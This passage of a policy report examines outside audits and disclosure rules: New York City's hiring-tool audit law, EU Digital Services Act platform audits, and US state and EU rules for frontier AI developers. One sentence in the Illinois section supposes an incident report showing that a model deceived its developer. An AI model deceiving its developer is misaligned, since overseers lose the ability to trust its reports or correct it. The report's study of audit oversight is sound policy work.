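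| Who could read it | Anyone who signed an agreement | Anyone who finds the employer's page |

The minimum disclosure under the city's law would show a job applicant more directly than ORCAA's report whether HireVue's software favoured men, though a specialist would learn more from the report about what might be wrong with the software. Neither document would include the auditor's fee. In January 2023, HireVue said that auditors had also begun testing several of its algorithms under the city's proposed rules, and that it would post the results.

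### Looking for the audits

*Null Compliance*, by Wright and colleagues (2024), is the best-known study of how many employers posted anything. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

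| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With no such jobs at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Even trained students found the search frustrating. When they failed to find an audit, they had clicked through an average of 19 pages. Most of the documents they took for audits were something else, such as diversity statements. One employer posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not apply to its software.

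The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the 5% may not hold for shops or warehouses. The search also took place only about four months after enforcement began. But Gerchick and colleagues kept looking until November 2024 and still found only 44 reports, covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. Nearly all of these companies use software to manage applications, though much of it may fall outside the law. The city keeps no public collection of audits, and the search took hundreds of hours. Some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, which makes it hard to see whether a tool has become fairer.

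The results that employers posted were suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then decided not to post the audit. Wright and colleagues knew of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8, though the employer may have stopped using the software in New York.

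Employers have a financial reason to behave like this. At $1,500 a day, the fine for a single continuing violation would reach $547,500 in a year, but only if somebody complained and the city acted. A published ratio of 0.67 could help a federal regulator or a rejected applicant to sue, and the law gives employers no protection against that, so a lawyer might well advise an employer not to publish. The researchers could not prove that this explains the missing low ratios. Another possible explanation is that companies with fairer software are quicker to have it audited.

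The 16 interviews by Groves and colleagues suggest that auditors struggle even with willing clients. The law places duties on employers, but the software usually belongs to a developer outside the city, which may not want to hand over data. The interviewees also disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The researchers sent 42 invitations, and some auditors with published reports declined, so the interviews are better evidence of what problems auditors face than of how common those problems are.

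### Why a missing audit is not a violation

Wright and colleagues call their main problem "null compliance". If an employer has posted no audit, an outsider cannot tell whether it has broken the law, because the employer decides whether the law covers its software and need not tell anyone what it decided. They list seven possible explanations for finding nothing:

| What may have happened | Does it break the law? |
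|---|---|
| The employer does not use such a tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It uses one and has decided that the law does not cover it | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but has chosen not to post it | Yes, if it is using the tool |
| It sends the notice to applicants by email or post | No, but it must still post the audit |
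| It has posted the documents where nobody can find them | Probably, since the summary must be easy to find |

The employers' replies show why the third row matters. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' email, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Some surely had no such software. Others may have used it but decided that a recruiter's opinion counted for slightly more than the score, which would exempt them from the law. Nobody outside a company can check how much weight its recruiters gave the score.

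The 5% is therefore not a compliance rate, because we don't know how many of the 391 employers used software that the law covers. If only 20 did, 18 posted audits would mean 90% compliance, but if 300 did, it would be 6%. The law may also have had good effects that aren't included in the count. One employer told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

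### The Comptroller's review and changes in 2026

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. DiNapoli's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), though one company may account for more than one of them. The difference still suggests that the city found few violations partly because it did not look hard.

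The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), reported that the department had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. It also called the department's handling of complaints inadequate. Enforcement by complaint is difficult because applicants who never learn that software rejected them don't know to complain.

DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. DCI sells these audits and stands to gain if employers expect stricter enforcement. It is not yet clear how much stricter the city has become. The duties to audit, publish and notify were still in force in August 2026, when *Designing for Ethical AI* described them. The city has also passed Local Law 25 of 2026, *A Local Law to conduct a study and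 publish a report*, which orders research into how these tools affect employees.

Both groups of researchers who searched for audits want a central public collection in a standard format, so that others don't have to spend hundreds of hours searching. A collection would not fix null compliance, because an employer that considers itself exempt would file nothing. Wright and colleagues would therefore extend the law to any software that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result. Some employers that barely look at the scores would then have to pay for an audit every year. It would be cheaper to require every employer that uses such software to file a short statement of why it thinks the law does or does not apply. The city could then check the reasons, and failing to file a statement would itself be a violation.

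## Platform audits under the EU Digital Services Act

The European Union requires large online platforms to publish far more than New York City requires of employers, who can comply with a page of rates and ratios. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as YouTube, TikTok and Google Search, must pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report. Most of the audit concerns duties such as handling complaints about illegal posts, but it also covers recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees. The law makes platforms disclose many of the terms that AI developers and their evaluators usually keep in confidential contracts.

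### From the contract to the published report

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act lets the platform choose its auditor. The auditor may not charge a fee that depends on the result, or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. It must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. This last rule is fairly narrow, since a firm could still advise the platform on its taxes.

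The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires the platform and the auditor to sign an agreement before the audit starts. The agreement lists every obligation the auditor will check, the dates of the work, the procedure for requesting data and a way to settle disputes. They must attach it to the report, along with any engagement letters. The auditor must also describe its planned criteria and tests, explain any later changes and justify its sample sizes. This resembles the advance registration that Brundage and colleagues recommend for AI audits, except that readers see the plan only after the audit.

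For each obligation, the auditor's conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The auditor must reach it with a "reasonable level of assurance", meaning high but not absolute confidence. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Auditors who cannot reach a conclusion must explain why.

Unless the overall opinion is positive, the auditor recommends specific measures, and the platform has one month to adopt a formal reply. The platform can reject a recommendation, but it must explain why and describe any alternative measures it has taken.

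Under Article 42, the platform must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, along with its reply to the audit and its own risk assessment. The platform may remove information that is confidential or could harm users, public security or the security of its service. The Commission and a national regulator still receive the complete text and the reasons for the removals.

In its guidance on these reports, the European Commission asks platforms to redact only in exceptional cases, to justify each redaction and to mark it visibly, for instance by blacking out the text. It warns that "silent redactions" would hide from the public whether and where text is missing, and it may treat an unjustified redaction as a breach of the law. Companies removed supporting details from METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 without any mark in the text, so the report would not have met this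 standard.

The table compares these rules with the six features of the audit card.

| Feature | What the rules require | What they do not expressly require |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Each team member's name, employer and tasks, and an overview of the team's qualifications | Team members' earlier jobs |
| What | Every obligation audited, and the period covered | What would make the findings obsolete |
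| How | Criteria, planned tests, changes to the plan, sample sizes and test results | A common method that would make reports comparable |
| Access | Dates of the work and the procedure for requesting data | Staff hours and budget |
| Integrity | A declaration of interests, proof of independence, and the contracts | The fee, or how the platform chose the auditor |
| Review | A check in the next yearly audit that the platform followed the audit rules | An outside review before publication |

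The rules are strongest on integrity, where the AI evaluation reports scored by Staufer and colleagues did worst. They are weaker on review, because the same firm often carries out the next audit and then only has to explain what it did to stay objective about its own earlier work.

Auditors have not always disclosed as much as the template calls for. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that some reports included a table of testing methods, while in others the auditors did not consistently explain how they had tested each obligation.

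### The first two rounds

Nineteen services published their first audit reports in late 2024. Zornetta (2026) examined all of them in *Beyond Self-Reporting* and found that three large accounting firms had done nearly all the audits. Zornetta credits EY with nine, but the article names ten EY clients. Counting those ten, Deloitte's four and KPMG's three, the three firms did 17 of the 19 audits. The consulting firm FTI audited X, and Holistic AI, a smaller specialist, audited Wikipedia.

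KPMG's analysis compares this round with the 23 reports published in late 2025. KPMG audits some of the platforms itself, so it has an interest in how the audit system is perceived.

| | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reports | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Positive conclusions on single obligations | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
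| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG had earlier classed 18 of the 19 first-round reports as negative, grouping qualified opinions with adverse ones. Zornetta counts many findings as "partly compliant", so the two analyses cannot be combined.

The overall opinion is almost useless for comparing platforms, because a negative conclusion on any one obligation makes the whole opinion negative. If a platform had 60 obligations, each with an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, its chance of a negative overall opinion would be about 98%. In 2025 only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive opinion. To compare platforms, readers need the conclusions on individual obligations, which the law requires auditors to publish.

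These conclusions generally became more favourable in the second round. However, negative conclusions rose from 15% to 43% on the duty to promptly tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to appeal, so auditors had not simply become more lenient.

Wikipedia's results changed the most. In the first round, by Zornetta's count, it complied with all 77 obligations that applied to it. A year later, with the same auditor, it had the highest share of negative conclusions of any platform. Wikipedia's compliance may have worsened, but it seems at least as likely that the auditor became stricter or changed its method.

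None of these analyses counts the redactions. If platforms follow the Commission's guidance, readers could count the blacked-out passages, but they could not judge whether the hidden text deserved protection.

### One finding, from X's duty to its new auditor

Readers can follow the reasoning behind a finding in FTI's first report on X from start to finish. Under Article 34 of the Act, each platform must annually assess its "systemic risks", such as harm to fundamental rights, public debate or public health. It must consider how its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data affect those risks. FTI checked whether X had done this between August 2023 and August 2024.

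Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that FTI found basic gaps in X's written assessment under all four factors listed in the law. FTI appears to have mainly compared the assessment with those factors. X claimed to have separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but did not produce that assessment.

FTI also examined a policy that X calls "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", under which X leaves more borderline posts online but limits their spread. X had treated the policy only as a way to reduce risk. FTI thought that leaving the posts up could also create risk, and expected X to assess both effects.

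FTI reached a negative conclusion on both the factors X should have considered and its measures to reduce the risks. It was the only auditor in the first round to give a negative conclusion on these duties. FTI reached no conclusion on whether X had kept the supporting documents, because it could not verify that they existed.

X refused to carry out the recommendations. It argued that the Commission was already investigating the same duties, that their meaning was uncertain, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. It then hired a new auditor, BDO, which reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

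Albert thinks X chose an auditor it could expect to withhold judgement. This is plausible, though X has not given that reason. Of the 19 services with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors, and AliExpress appears to have moved to FTI, judging by a reference in Zornetta's article. Services therefore don't always change auditors to get a more lenient one.

According to KPMG, BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of ongoing investigations, although it reached no negative conclusion on any single obligation. The delegated regulation requires at least one negative conclusion for a negative opinion.

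Publication let outsiders see that X had rejected the finding and replaced the auditor, but did not prevent either. In a voluntary audit with confidential terms, X could have kept FTI's report private and published only BDO's.

### Obligations without a conclusion

The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advises auditors that they should often withhold a conclusion on an obligation if the Commission is already investigating the platform over it. The Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen, and a conclusion reached without it could be wrong.

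In the first round of audits, auditors reached no conclusion on 110 of about 1,300 applicable obligations (8%), based on adding up the figures in Zornetta's table. They attributed 53 of these cases to investigations, all at AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. In the other 57, they lacked evidence, most often at Booking.com (30) and Zalando (18). The totals are approximate because the table shows no violations at Zalando, while the article describes one.

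The 8% understates the problem because the missing conclusions concern some of the most important duties. In the second round, auditors reached no conclusion for about 18% of the platforms whose risk assessments they examined. The share was 24% for one of the rules on researchers' access to data.

Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, argues that nothing in Article 37 allows auditors to skip an obligation because of an investigation. Platforms may redact sensitive findings from the public version, but that is no reason for auditors to avoid making them. EY reported that Facebook cooperated fully and did not limit the audit, so lack of access does not explain the skipped obligations. Albert suspects that auditors fear legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

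The auditors' argument has some merit. Zornetta notes that FTI found X compliant with its duty to give researchers access to public data, contrary to the Commission's preliminary findings. But an auditor could report what it tested, give a provisional conclusion and warn that the Commission may know more. Readers would learn more from that than from silence, and the Commission would get a second opinion. As of December 2025, the Commission had not formally addressed the practice.

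### How far auditors tested the algorithms

For its audit of YouTube, EY inspected the recommender system's code and documentation and found that the main parameters matched YouTube's public description. This is deeper access than most outside testers of frontier models get. But EY stated that it gave no "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements.

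EY's audit shows that YouTube describes its recommender accurately, but not whether the recommender pushes people towards harmful videos. EY explained that algorithms may not always work as intended and may contain their programmers' biases, but Holznagel replies that these are reasons to test the algorithms.

The delegated regulation partly permits this caution. Auditors must analyse information about algorithmic systems in every audit, but have to run tests only if they have "reasonable doubts" about a platform's compliance or think tests are necessary. Holznagel thinks research, journalism and whistleblowers have already supplied plenty of reasons for doubt.

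KPMG found no negative conclusions on recommender systems in the second round, whereas between 13% and 25% were negative a year earlier, depending on the rule. These rules require platforms to explain the main parameters and to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, so a platform could comply and still have a recommender that spreads dangerous material. Many platforms also gave little detail about the weight of each parameter.

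Some tests were very small. EY checked whether Facebook confirms receipt of illegal content reports by inspecting "a submission" and seeing that a receipt had gone out. The published description does not show whether EY tried different forms, users or routes through the site. Holznagel notes that testers under an earlier German law sent platforms a substantial number of notices to see how they responded.

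Deloitte ran a more demanding check at Zalando, an online clothing shop. It recalculated the content moderation figures that the law requires platforms to publish, applying Zalando's own methods to Zalando's internal data. Its results differed from the published figures, and it reached a negative conclusion. As in the Gujarat trial, comparison with a second set of figures revealed the error. Recalculation works well for counts of moderation decisions, but no comparable calculation exists for a platform's effect on public debate.

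### Benchmarks that the platforms write

Auditors also need a standard to test against, and the law is often vague. It requires platforms to act "without undue delay" and to suspend users who "frequently" post obviously illegal content, but doesn't specify how many hours or posts. The delegated regulation lets auditors base their criteria on information from the platform, including the platform's own benchmarks.

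In the Facebook audit, EY mostly copied its criteria from the text of the law and added Facebook's own definitions where the company had them. Facebook defined a timely decision on one kind of complaint as one made within 72 hours. It interpreted "frequently" as at least seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour block. Holznagel found no place where EY told Facebook that any of its definitions was inadequate.

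The published contract helps to explain this. EY and Meta had agreed that EY would not provide "opinions of legal interpretation". Because the contract was public, an outside lawyer could find this clause and use it to criticise the audit. This is a good argument for requiring evaluators of frontier models to publish their terms.

Zornetta reports that large accounting firms objected during the Commission's consultation to letting auditors choose the criteria, saying this would make reports harder to compare and might threaten auditors' independence. One respondent also wanted the Commission to require only "limited assurance", in which the auditor states that it found no sign of a serious misstatement. Reasonable assurance requires the auditor to affirm that the information is materially correct, and few firms had ever done that for something as hard to measure as a platform's effect on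 society.

The Commission wanted to leave room for good practices to develop. Holznagel accepts that different auditors may read the law differently, as courts do, as long as they do interpret it. This seems reasonable for a new law. After several rounds of audits, however, the Commission could adopt the better benchmarks and let every auditor use them, which would also make it harder for a platform to write its own benchmarks.

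### Large firms that the platform pays

The Digital Services Act requires auditors to be independent of the platforms they audit, but the platforms pay them. According to Zornetta, many of the accounting firms already had business relationships with the platforms, and most audits relied heavily on the platforms' own processes and documents. The Act also limits who can do the audits, since auditors must have technical skill and experience with risk management, and must not have recently done related work for the platform. Specialist auditors such as Holistic AI are still rare.

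Large firms bring established procedures. Most of the first-round auditors used ISAE 3000, an international standard for examining non-financial information, which covers planning, evidence and quality control. The auditors of X and Wikipedia did not use it, and their reports did not clearly explain what they used instead. A critical auditor like FTI may therefore be harder to check in some respects than a cautious one.

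The Digital Services Act is roughly the reverse of the Gujarat trial, since it requires companies to publish their audit reports but lets them choose and pay the auditor. The reports so far suggest that auditors hired this way are willing to report many violations, at least of rules that are easy to check, but are much more cautious about judging the company's largest risks.

Tech Policy Press called the first round of reports the most comprehensive and independent analysis of large platforms to date. The Commission had hoped that publication would also let the public compare platforms. Zornetta found this nearly impossible in the first round because the auditors covered different periods and used different methods.

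### ChatGPT's first audit

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, which made it the first AI chatbot to face these audits. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* that OpenAI had until the end of November to comply.

The designation rests on ChatGPT's ability to search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the law defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites". ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users, more than three times the threshold for designation. OpenAI now has to assess and reduce the risks of that function, give researchers access to data and pay for a yearly audit.

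Under the delegated regulation, the first audit covers a period that starts four months after the Commission notifies the company of its designation, and the auditor must finish within a year of that start. If OpenAI was notified on the day it was designated, the audit report is due by about the end of December 2027, and OpenAI could publish it as late as March 2028. By then, OpenAI will probably have replaced the models that the auditor examined first.

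The report may also be shorter than those on social media platforms. In the first round, 32 obligations applied to Bing and 34 to Google Search, compared with 60 or more for most other services. The auditor will have to check whether OpenAI properly assessed the risks of ChatGPT's search, but not necessarily what the underlying model could do in other settings, which the EU AI Act covers.

In practice, it may be hard to separate ChatGPT's search function from the rest of the service. If someone asks ChatGPT about a medicine, the answer may draw on web pages, what the model learned in training, or both. OpenAI and its auditor will have to decide how much of this counts as search. They must attach their agreement to the audit report, so readers should at least be able to see which obligations they included.

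## Laws on frontier models and what they require to be published

In early 2025 Staufer and colleagues checked which of 21 laws, official guidelines and company policies required or recommended reporting each item on the audit card. Fifteen covered what the auditors tested, and 16 covered some form of review. Only 8 called for disclosure about the integrity of the process, such as who chose and paid the auditors, and only 2 called for disclosure about the auditors' access and resources.

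Even these figures overstate what the law requires, because a recommendation earned the same point as a legal duty. Three of the eight integrity points went to Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta's own policies, which the companies could change. One of the two access points went to a non-binding international scientific report. Of the six countries and regions scored on their regulation, only the European Union earned a point for either integrity or access, and that was partly for a draft.

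Three states, California, Illinois and Virginia, have since begun to build a system of outside audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published in October 2026. The coalition campaigned for these laws, commenting on the Illinois bill and testifying for the California ones. The three states have taken very different approaches, and only Illinois requires an audit.

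### California's disclosure law

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the report. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* presents as the successor to SB 1047. SB 53 requires developers to publish documents about their own safety work but does not require an audit.

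SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model (DLA Piper, 2025). A large developer (one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue) must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. The statement "Two outside organisations tested the model before release" would arguably satisfy the requirement on third-party evaluators, even though it leaves out who they were, any ties they had to the developer and what they found.

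Large developers must also publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. They may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), reports of serious incidents and summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally go only to the state, and the public cannot obtain either through a public-records request.

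An earlier version of SB 53 would have required a yearly audit starting in 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee chose that date to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators removed the clause before passing the bill. The public would have gained little from the audits directly, because the auditor would have sent a high-level summary to the state's attorney general, and the bill exempted that summary from public-records requests.

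Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without strong outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. This seems plausible, because an official can easily see that a company has published no report, but would struggle to tell from a published summary that it had left out an important doubt. METR found such an omission in Anthropic's August risk report only because it could read the private version.

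*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) is a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study of California's SB 53, published a year after the law passed. It describes a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. The study presents SB 53 as a critical first step that will generate evidence for later policy, and notes that it has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. California has so far done more to trust companies than to check their claims, and the study calls for the state to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

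The Carnegie study is also a good example of how to disclose ties briefly. Notes under the list of contributors state that one writer now works at Anthropic, two at Coefficient Giving and one at the California office that receives companies' reports, and that an adviser now works at OpenAI. The notes also give each person's affiliation when they did the work. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, which covers only simultaneous employment, would not have required most of these disclosures. Another writer works at Transluce, which evaluates AI models and could benefit from the stronger ecosystem the study recommends.

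### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois passed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in May 2026 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it is the first state law to require yearly outside audits of large AI developers. The audit requirement begins in January 2028.

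The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor checks whether the company has written, published and followed a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and whether it has published the required transparency reports. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident of certain kinds could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

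The audit therefore tests whether a company follows its own rules, not whether those rules are strict enough. The White House accord has the same weakness, although here the public will at least be able to compare the audit report with the published framework.

The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor and the company it audits may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The act does not define a financial interest. Shares would presumably count, so if Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire, Goodfire could not audit Anthropic. It could still audit OpenAI, Anthropic's rival. It is less clear whether the ban would cover Accenture, which earns money by helping clients adopt AI, or METR, which accepts free tokens.

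The auditor's report must cover the company's compliance, any material deviations and the reasons for them, and the quality of its internal controls. It must also describe the method and the kinds of information reviewed, list the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest they had, and explain how the auditor manages them. The lead auditor signs the report. Brundage and colleagues had recommended signatures for AI audits a few months earlier.

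Readers will therefore learn more about integrity than they could from any of the seven outside reports that Staufer and colleagues scored. But the act does not require the auditor to state its fee, how the company selected it, or how many days it spent on the work.

### Who sees the redacted text

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must post a summary of the findings and a redacted copy on its website. It may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow.

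These rules probably would not have made public much of the evidence missing from METR's November assessment, because estimates of algorithmic progress and measurements from training look like trade secrets. But Anthropic would have had to publish its own justification for removing them. The act also does not allow companies to remove a finding because it is embarrassing.

It is unclear who would catch a company that did so anyway. The Illinois attorney general and the state's emergency management agency receive the same redacted copy as the public, and if they ask for access to the report, they get it "with redactions". The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, gives regulators the full text of a platform audit. Illinois does exempt any unredacted audit report it holds from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently thought officials might obtain one, perhaps during an investigation.

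The auditor will know what is missing but may not be free to object in public. The company can impose confidentiality, forbid note-taking and allow the auditor to read documents only on its premises. These precautions are reasonable when the documents describe how to train a frontier model or get around its safeguards. But the act does not give the auditor a right to publish, or to tell readers that a redaction removed the main evidence for a conclusion. METR had the right to tell readers about such redactions at Anthropic, under a voluntary agreement.

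Penalties are also small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. For a company that just qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue.

The act bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This ban could matter more than its place in the act suggests. The auditor checks compliance with it and can read unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act, so the auditor will compare the published and unredacted versions every year. It is uncertain whether the ban would have covered Anthropic's sentence about the speed of its research, because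 that sentence concerned a possible cause of catastrophic risk rather than the risk itself.

Developers must report other information to the state but need not publish it. Every three months, large developers must normally send the emergency management agency a summary of any assessments of the risks from internal use of their models. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 2029 the agency will publish anonymised, combined information about incidents, so the public may learn that a model deceived its developer but not which model it was.

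### Rules for auditors in California and Virginia

In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two bills about AI auditors, CIO Dive reported. The first, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

The conflict-of-interest rules in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) are more detailed than those in Illinois. Auditors must turn down work if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They may not audit controls they helped design, a practice that was one of Avani Desai's main worries about the White House accord. They also may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. Anyone who had material responsibility for the audit's subject at the client within the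 past 12 months is barred from working on it.

The law bars auditors from taking a job with the client only while the audit is under way, so an auditor could accept one days after signing a favourable report. An earlier version would have barred this for 12 months after the audit. Licensed accountants are exempt from the independence rules if they follow their profession's own standards.

AB 1405 also requires auditors to describe the limitations of their work, including anything they did not assess and any material gaps in their evidence or access. They must supply the documentation needed to support their results. All of this goes to the client, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. The public register lists each auditor's certifications and the standards it applies, but not its findings.

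The second law, SB 813, requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. They may charge the companies they assess, provided the fee does not depend on the result. Each year they must report to the agency and the legislature on their methods and any funding changes that bear on their independence. The law expressly does not require any developer to hire one (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

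Early versions of SB 813 gave developers a strong reason to pay for an audit. One would have made certification a defence against lawsuits over injuries caused by an AI model. A later version replaced this with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. In the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not settle it. This rule is better for injured people and lowers the value of a lenient certificate, but it gives developers less reason to pay for an audit.

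For now, California has careful rules for audits that it does not require. This was partly planned, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee explained in 2025 that AB 1405 would prepare for audits that the law might require in future. MLex (2026) also expects further rules.

Virginia's HB 797 only requires a legislative commission to study how the state might license AI auditors and to recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027. The state has not yet decided what auditors would have to disclose.

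### The European code of practice

The European Union has dealt with the same gaps by having developers send more information to the regulator. Its AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice, finished in July 2025, describes how to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the act.

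A signatory whose model is powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk sends a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The code also asks for independent outside evaluators to test the model, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. The report should explain why the developer chose its evaluators and what access and resources they received.

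As written, this covers the selection of evaluators and their access, two of the subjects that Staufer and colleagues found most neglected. The public sees much less, because signatories publish only a summary of the report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out sensitive material. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) contrasts California, where disclosures go on a public website, with the EU, where similar ones go directly to regulators.

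The AI Office can read details that no company would publish, including some that would help an attacker. But outsiders cannot check whether the office noticed a weak evaluator or acted on it, and a regulator with a small technical staff may miss something an outside specialist would have seen.

### The same questions for each law

The table compares the four sets of rules that are already fixed.

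| Question | California, SB 53 | Illinois | California, AB 1405 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an outside audit required? | No | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | Outside tests of models with systemic risk, with exceptions |
| Who may do it? | No rules | A competent auditor with no financial interest in the developer, or the reverse | Registered auditors who meet independence rules, from 2029 | Qualified, independent evaluators |
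| Must anyone declare ties? | No | Yes, in the audit report | Auditors must refuse work if a tie would impair independence | The developer explains its choice of evaluators to the regulator |
| What reaches the public? | The framework and summaries of risk assessments | The same, plus a summary of the audit and a redacted report | The register of auditors | Summaries, where necessary for assessing or reducing risk |
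| What reaches only the regulator? | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks | Complaints about auditors | The full report on the model |
| How are redactions justified? | The developer describes their character and the reason | The developer describes their character and the reason | Auditors may make reasonable redactions to their published procedures to protect trade secrets | Developers may remove sensitive material from summaries |

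Of these laws, only the Illinois act will require public disclosure of an auditor's conflicts of interest. Information about auditors' access is now intended for the AI Office in Europe and the audited company in California. Illinois comes closest to making it public because its auditors must describe the information they reviewed, but they could do so without saying how little time they had to review it.

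None of the four requires anyone to publish the auditor's fee or the contract. The EU already makes large online platforms attach the contract to their audit reports, and legislators could copy that requirement for frontier models.

### Federal bills and the developers' positions

On 15 September 2026 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan federal bill that would require independent audits of the largest developers' models. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, the company had supported state laws but until then had never backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. Two weeks later it signed the White House accord, under which audits are voluntary and nobody has to publish them.

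A large developer has practical reasons to want a federal rule, which would bind competitors that might otherwise save money by skipping audits and would be cheaper to follow than several sets of requirements. Similar reasoning seems to have helped the Illinois bill. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that legislators modelled the bill on the California and New York laws at the urging of industry lobbyists, who wanted a "de facto" national standard.

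The industry is divided, however. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* describes the audit requirement as contentious among some industry groups, and trade associations including TechCA opposed AB 1405 in 2025. Audits were Illinois's main addition to the California model, so companies that wanted matching state laws did not quite get them.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three other proposals in Congress, none of which is law. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so developers would no longer choose who examines them. This would address the conflict of interest that worries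 critics most, though governments have so far published little about their own tests.

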